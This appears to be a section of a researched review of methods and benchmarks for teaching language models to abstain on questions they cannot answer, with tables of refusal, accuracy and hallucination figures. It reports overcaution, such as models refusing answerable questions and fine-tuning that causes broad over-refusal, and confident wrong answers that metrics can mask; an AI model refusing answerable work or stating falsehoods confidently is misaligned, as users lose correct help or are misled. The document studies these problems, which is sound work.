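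*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, published in October 2025, proposes a measure that distinguishes models that refuse the right questions from models that simply refuse often. Its Refusal Index is the rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it would get it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

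A single response doesn't show either probability, so the researchers estimate the index from two passes. The second pass forces an answer to each question the model refused in the first. Each question then falls into one of four groups, by whether the model refused it and whether its answer was wrong. The researchers assume that refusal and error each happen when a hidden, normally distributed score passes a cut-off. They set the two cut-offs from the overall refusal and error rates, then find the correlation ρ between the scores that best reproduces the four counts. The index is (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

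To test whether the index measures something other than caution, five models were given four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. Across prompts, the standard deviation averaged 39% of the mean for the refusal rate and 9% for the index. Telling a model to be careful therefore mainly changes how often it refuses, with little effect on which questions it refuses first.

The table shows some of the 16 models they tested on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions.

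| Model | Correct | Refused | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5% | 74% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 50% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5% | 71% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.12 |

Qwen 2.5 72B and GLM-4.5-Air have almost identical rates in the first two columns but very different indices, which implies that GLM-4.5-Air could have answered more of the questions it refused. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, and model size was not strongly related to the index. Model family was the best predictor, which suggests that developers' training methods matter a good deal, although the study can't show which part of the training is responsible.

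The index does not measure how often a model refuses, so a model could rank questions well and still refuse far too many, as Claude 3.5 Haiku may have done. It is also noisy, with a 95% interval for that model of 0.41 to 0.63. It can't be calculated from fabricated questions alone, because every answer to them is wrong, so refusal has nothing to correlate with. A developer would need to measure it on real questions before and after training on fabricated ones. If the refusal rate rose and the index stayed the same, the training would have made the model more cautious without improving its judgement.

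### Labels from the model's own uncertainty

Instead of declaring in advance what a model doesn't know, a developer can use signs of its uncertainty. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" counted as one answer. They then calculated

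SE ≈ −Σ<sub>i</sub> (|C<sub>i</sub>|/10) · log(|C<sub>i</sub>|/10)

where |C<sub>i</sub>| is the number of answers in group *i*. The result is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.3 if all ten differ. Questions above a chosen threshold got the target "I don't know the answer", and the rest got the model's own usual answer. This needs no answer key and adds no facts that the model lacks.

Compared with R-Tuning and its variant based on inconsistent answers, Tjandra and colleagues report up to 30.1% less hallucination in sentence-length answers and 8.7% less in short ones. Their measure takes lost answers into account. With C correct and I wrong answers to D questions, it is

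AED = √[(I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)]

and lower is better. They give the example of a model that answers 2,500 questions with 70% accuracy, then learns to answer only ten, still with 70% accuracy. Accuracy on answered questions doesn't change, but the distance rises from 0.30 to 0.71. The formula is lenient towards guessing, however. A model that abstains on everything also gets 0.71, and one that answers everything and is wrong 70% of the time gets 0.70.

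An and Xu's method, FISCORE (October 2025), uses the agreement between answers as a reward. The model gives ten answers to a question and marks each "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counting as abstaining. An answer earns a point for "sure" if at least five of the ten share its meaning, and for "unsure" if fewer do. A separate reward for correct answers discourages the model from repeating the same false answer. The agreement reward can teach the model to mark one answer "sure" and another answer to the same question "unsure", whereas semantic entropy gives the whole question one score.

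An and Xu compared these methods in the Llama 3 experiment where R-Tuning sharply lowered accuracy on questions outside its training set. The abstention score is the harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall. The last row is calculated from the share of questions the original model got wrong.

| Training | TriviaQA correct | Abstention score | Science exam correct | Abstention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
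| None | 68.4% | – | 65.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning on semantic entropy | 24.0% | 50.7 | 9.2% | 50.4 |
| Reward based on semantic entropy | 47.3% | 60.2 | 46.4% | 51.2 |
| FISCORE | 61.7% | 62.0 | 52.4% | 53.3 |
| Refusing every question | 0% | 48.0 | 0% | 51.5 |

Fine-tuning on semantic entropy lost nearly two-thirds of the correct trivia answers, and its abstention score was barely above that of a model that refuses everything. Training on the same questions with a reward instead kept twice as many correct answers, so supervised fine-tuning itself seems to have caused much of the over-refusal. FISCORE kept about 90% of the correct trivia answers and also abstained better. On the science questions, no method scored much higher on abstention than a model that refuses everything, so FISCORE's main advantage there was keeping more correct answers.

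FISCORE scored lower than R-Tuning at abstaining on the kind of question used in training (67.1 against 79.6), though it answered more of those questions correctly than the original model did. Agreement among a model's answers is also an imperfect sign of knowledge. If the model always wrongly places Rockford's airport in Chicago, semantic entropy labels the question as one the model should answer, and FISCORE rewards its confidence.

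These methods might work for many invented entities without special examples, because a model that makes up a festival's location will often give a different one each time.

### Adjusting abstention after training

All these methods fix a threshold during training, although the right one depends on how bad a mistake would be for the user. Jain and colleagues instead taught a model to put a refusal marker before its replies, which lets the developer set the threshold after training. The developer makes the model refuse whenever the marker's probability exceeds a threshold T, and can raise or lower T to change the refusal rate without retraining.

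With one marker for all refusals, lowering T to 0.1 raised the share of answerable contrast questions that the model wrongly refused from 13.3% to 22.8%. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five markers for different reasons to refuse. Lowering T for two of them raised the refusal rate for those kinds of request from about 85% to 90% and 94%, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. A developer could similarly give "I don't know this" its own marker and adjust it separately from safety refusals.

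The marker's probability was not well calibrated at first. Temperature scaling, which rescales it with a single constant, reduced one version of the expected calibration error from 0.13 to 0.08. This brings the probabilities closer to the actual refusal rates, but it leaves the order of the questions essentially unchanged, so it can't make the model better at telling which ones to refuse. In the base-rate example, a developer could raise T from 0.5 to 0.98 because users rarely ask about fabricated names. That would help only if the model still gave invented names a higher probability of refusal than rare real ones.

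Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. It used Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, rescaled so that a correct answer earns 1 − *t* and a mistake loses *t*. The selector is a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs to predict whether the answer is correct. The table averages the answer rates over thresholds of 65% and 85% and combines the errors from both.

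| Method | TriviaQA answered | Wrong when answered | NQ-Open answered | Wrong when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Original model's confidence, rescaled | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector accepted 50% more answers than the rescaled confidence did, and fewer of them were wrong. The grading marked some valid answers as errors because their wording differed from the reference, but the selector still did better when the researchers corrected a sample.

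The gains from reinforcement learning varied too much between runs to be conclusive. The trained models also responded little to the stated threshold. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions answered by only about 2 percentage points, even in the best version. One obstacle, according to Terven and colleagues, is that if the model answers in every sampled response, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally, so comparing the responses doesn't favour abstaining.

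The selector's calibration did not carry over to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. The selector ranked answers to these queries better than the original confidence did, but only 54% of the answers it accepted at the 65% threshold were correct, and it scored lower overall than a system that never answers. It had learned its confidence from trivia questions, and the search queries were harder. The change is bigger for a model that is trained on fabricated names and famous facts and then used to answer questions about rare real things.

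### What current models do with obscure facts

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, shows how finished models trade abstention against error. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software. One, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

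The benchmark's main index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. A year later, Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The benchmark has changed versions since its launch, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but the improvement is very large.

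The leading models reach their scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its index of 46 means it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon's rate of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly. The remaining figures in Carbon's row are calculated from that rate and its index. They are approximate and count partial answers as abstentions.

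| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56% | 2% | 42% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Carbon gives 12 fewer correct answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5.1. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

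The last column is Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, which on its own is a poor measure of how well a model's abstentions match the gaps in its knowledge. The rate's denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so declining questions it could have answered lowers the rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can't have stored many of the answers, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the leaderboard in 2026. The index does penalise these lost correct answers, but it doesn't show whether a model lacked the fact or declined to give it.

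High abstention rates also hide large differences on KGHaluBench. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew its subjects at random from Wikidata and asked 25 models for a short overview of each, including three particular facts. An automatic check compared each overview with the subject's Wikipedia description and, if they matched, checked the facts. The middle columns are calculated from the published rates.

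| Model | Abstained | Overview did not match | Overview matched | Facts wrong in matching overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.9% | 21.8% | 22.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 3.9% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 6.6% | 44.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 7.4% | 82.6% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 21.5% | 78.1% | 37.7% |

GPT-oss-20B abstained more than any other model, yet half of the overviews it wrote failed to match the subject. GPT-5 mini abstained almost as often and was seldom wrong about what the subject was. Its abstentions clearly prevented many bad answers but may have prevented more good ones. If its overviews would otherwise have matched the subject as often as those of GPT-4.1 mini, which almost never abstained, then declining half the questions avoided about 18 mismatched overviews per 100 questions and lost about 32 matching ones.

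Robertson and colleagues give an abstention one point out of three, the same as an overview with one correct fact, so their scoring favours abstaining when a model expects to get fewer than one fact right. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini score nearly the same, 49.6% and 48.1%, although they behave differently. A user who wants to know what an obscure painting is would probably prefer GPT-4.1 mini, while someone who will repeat the details without checking them would be safer with GPT-5 mini.
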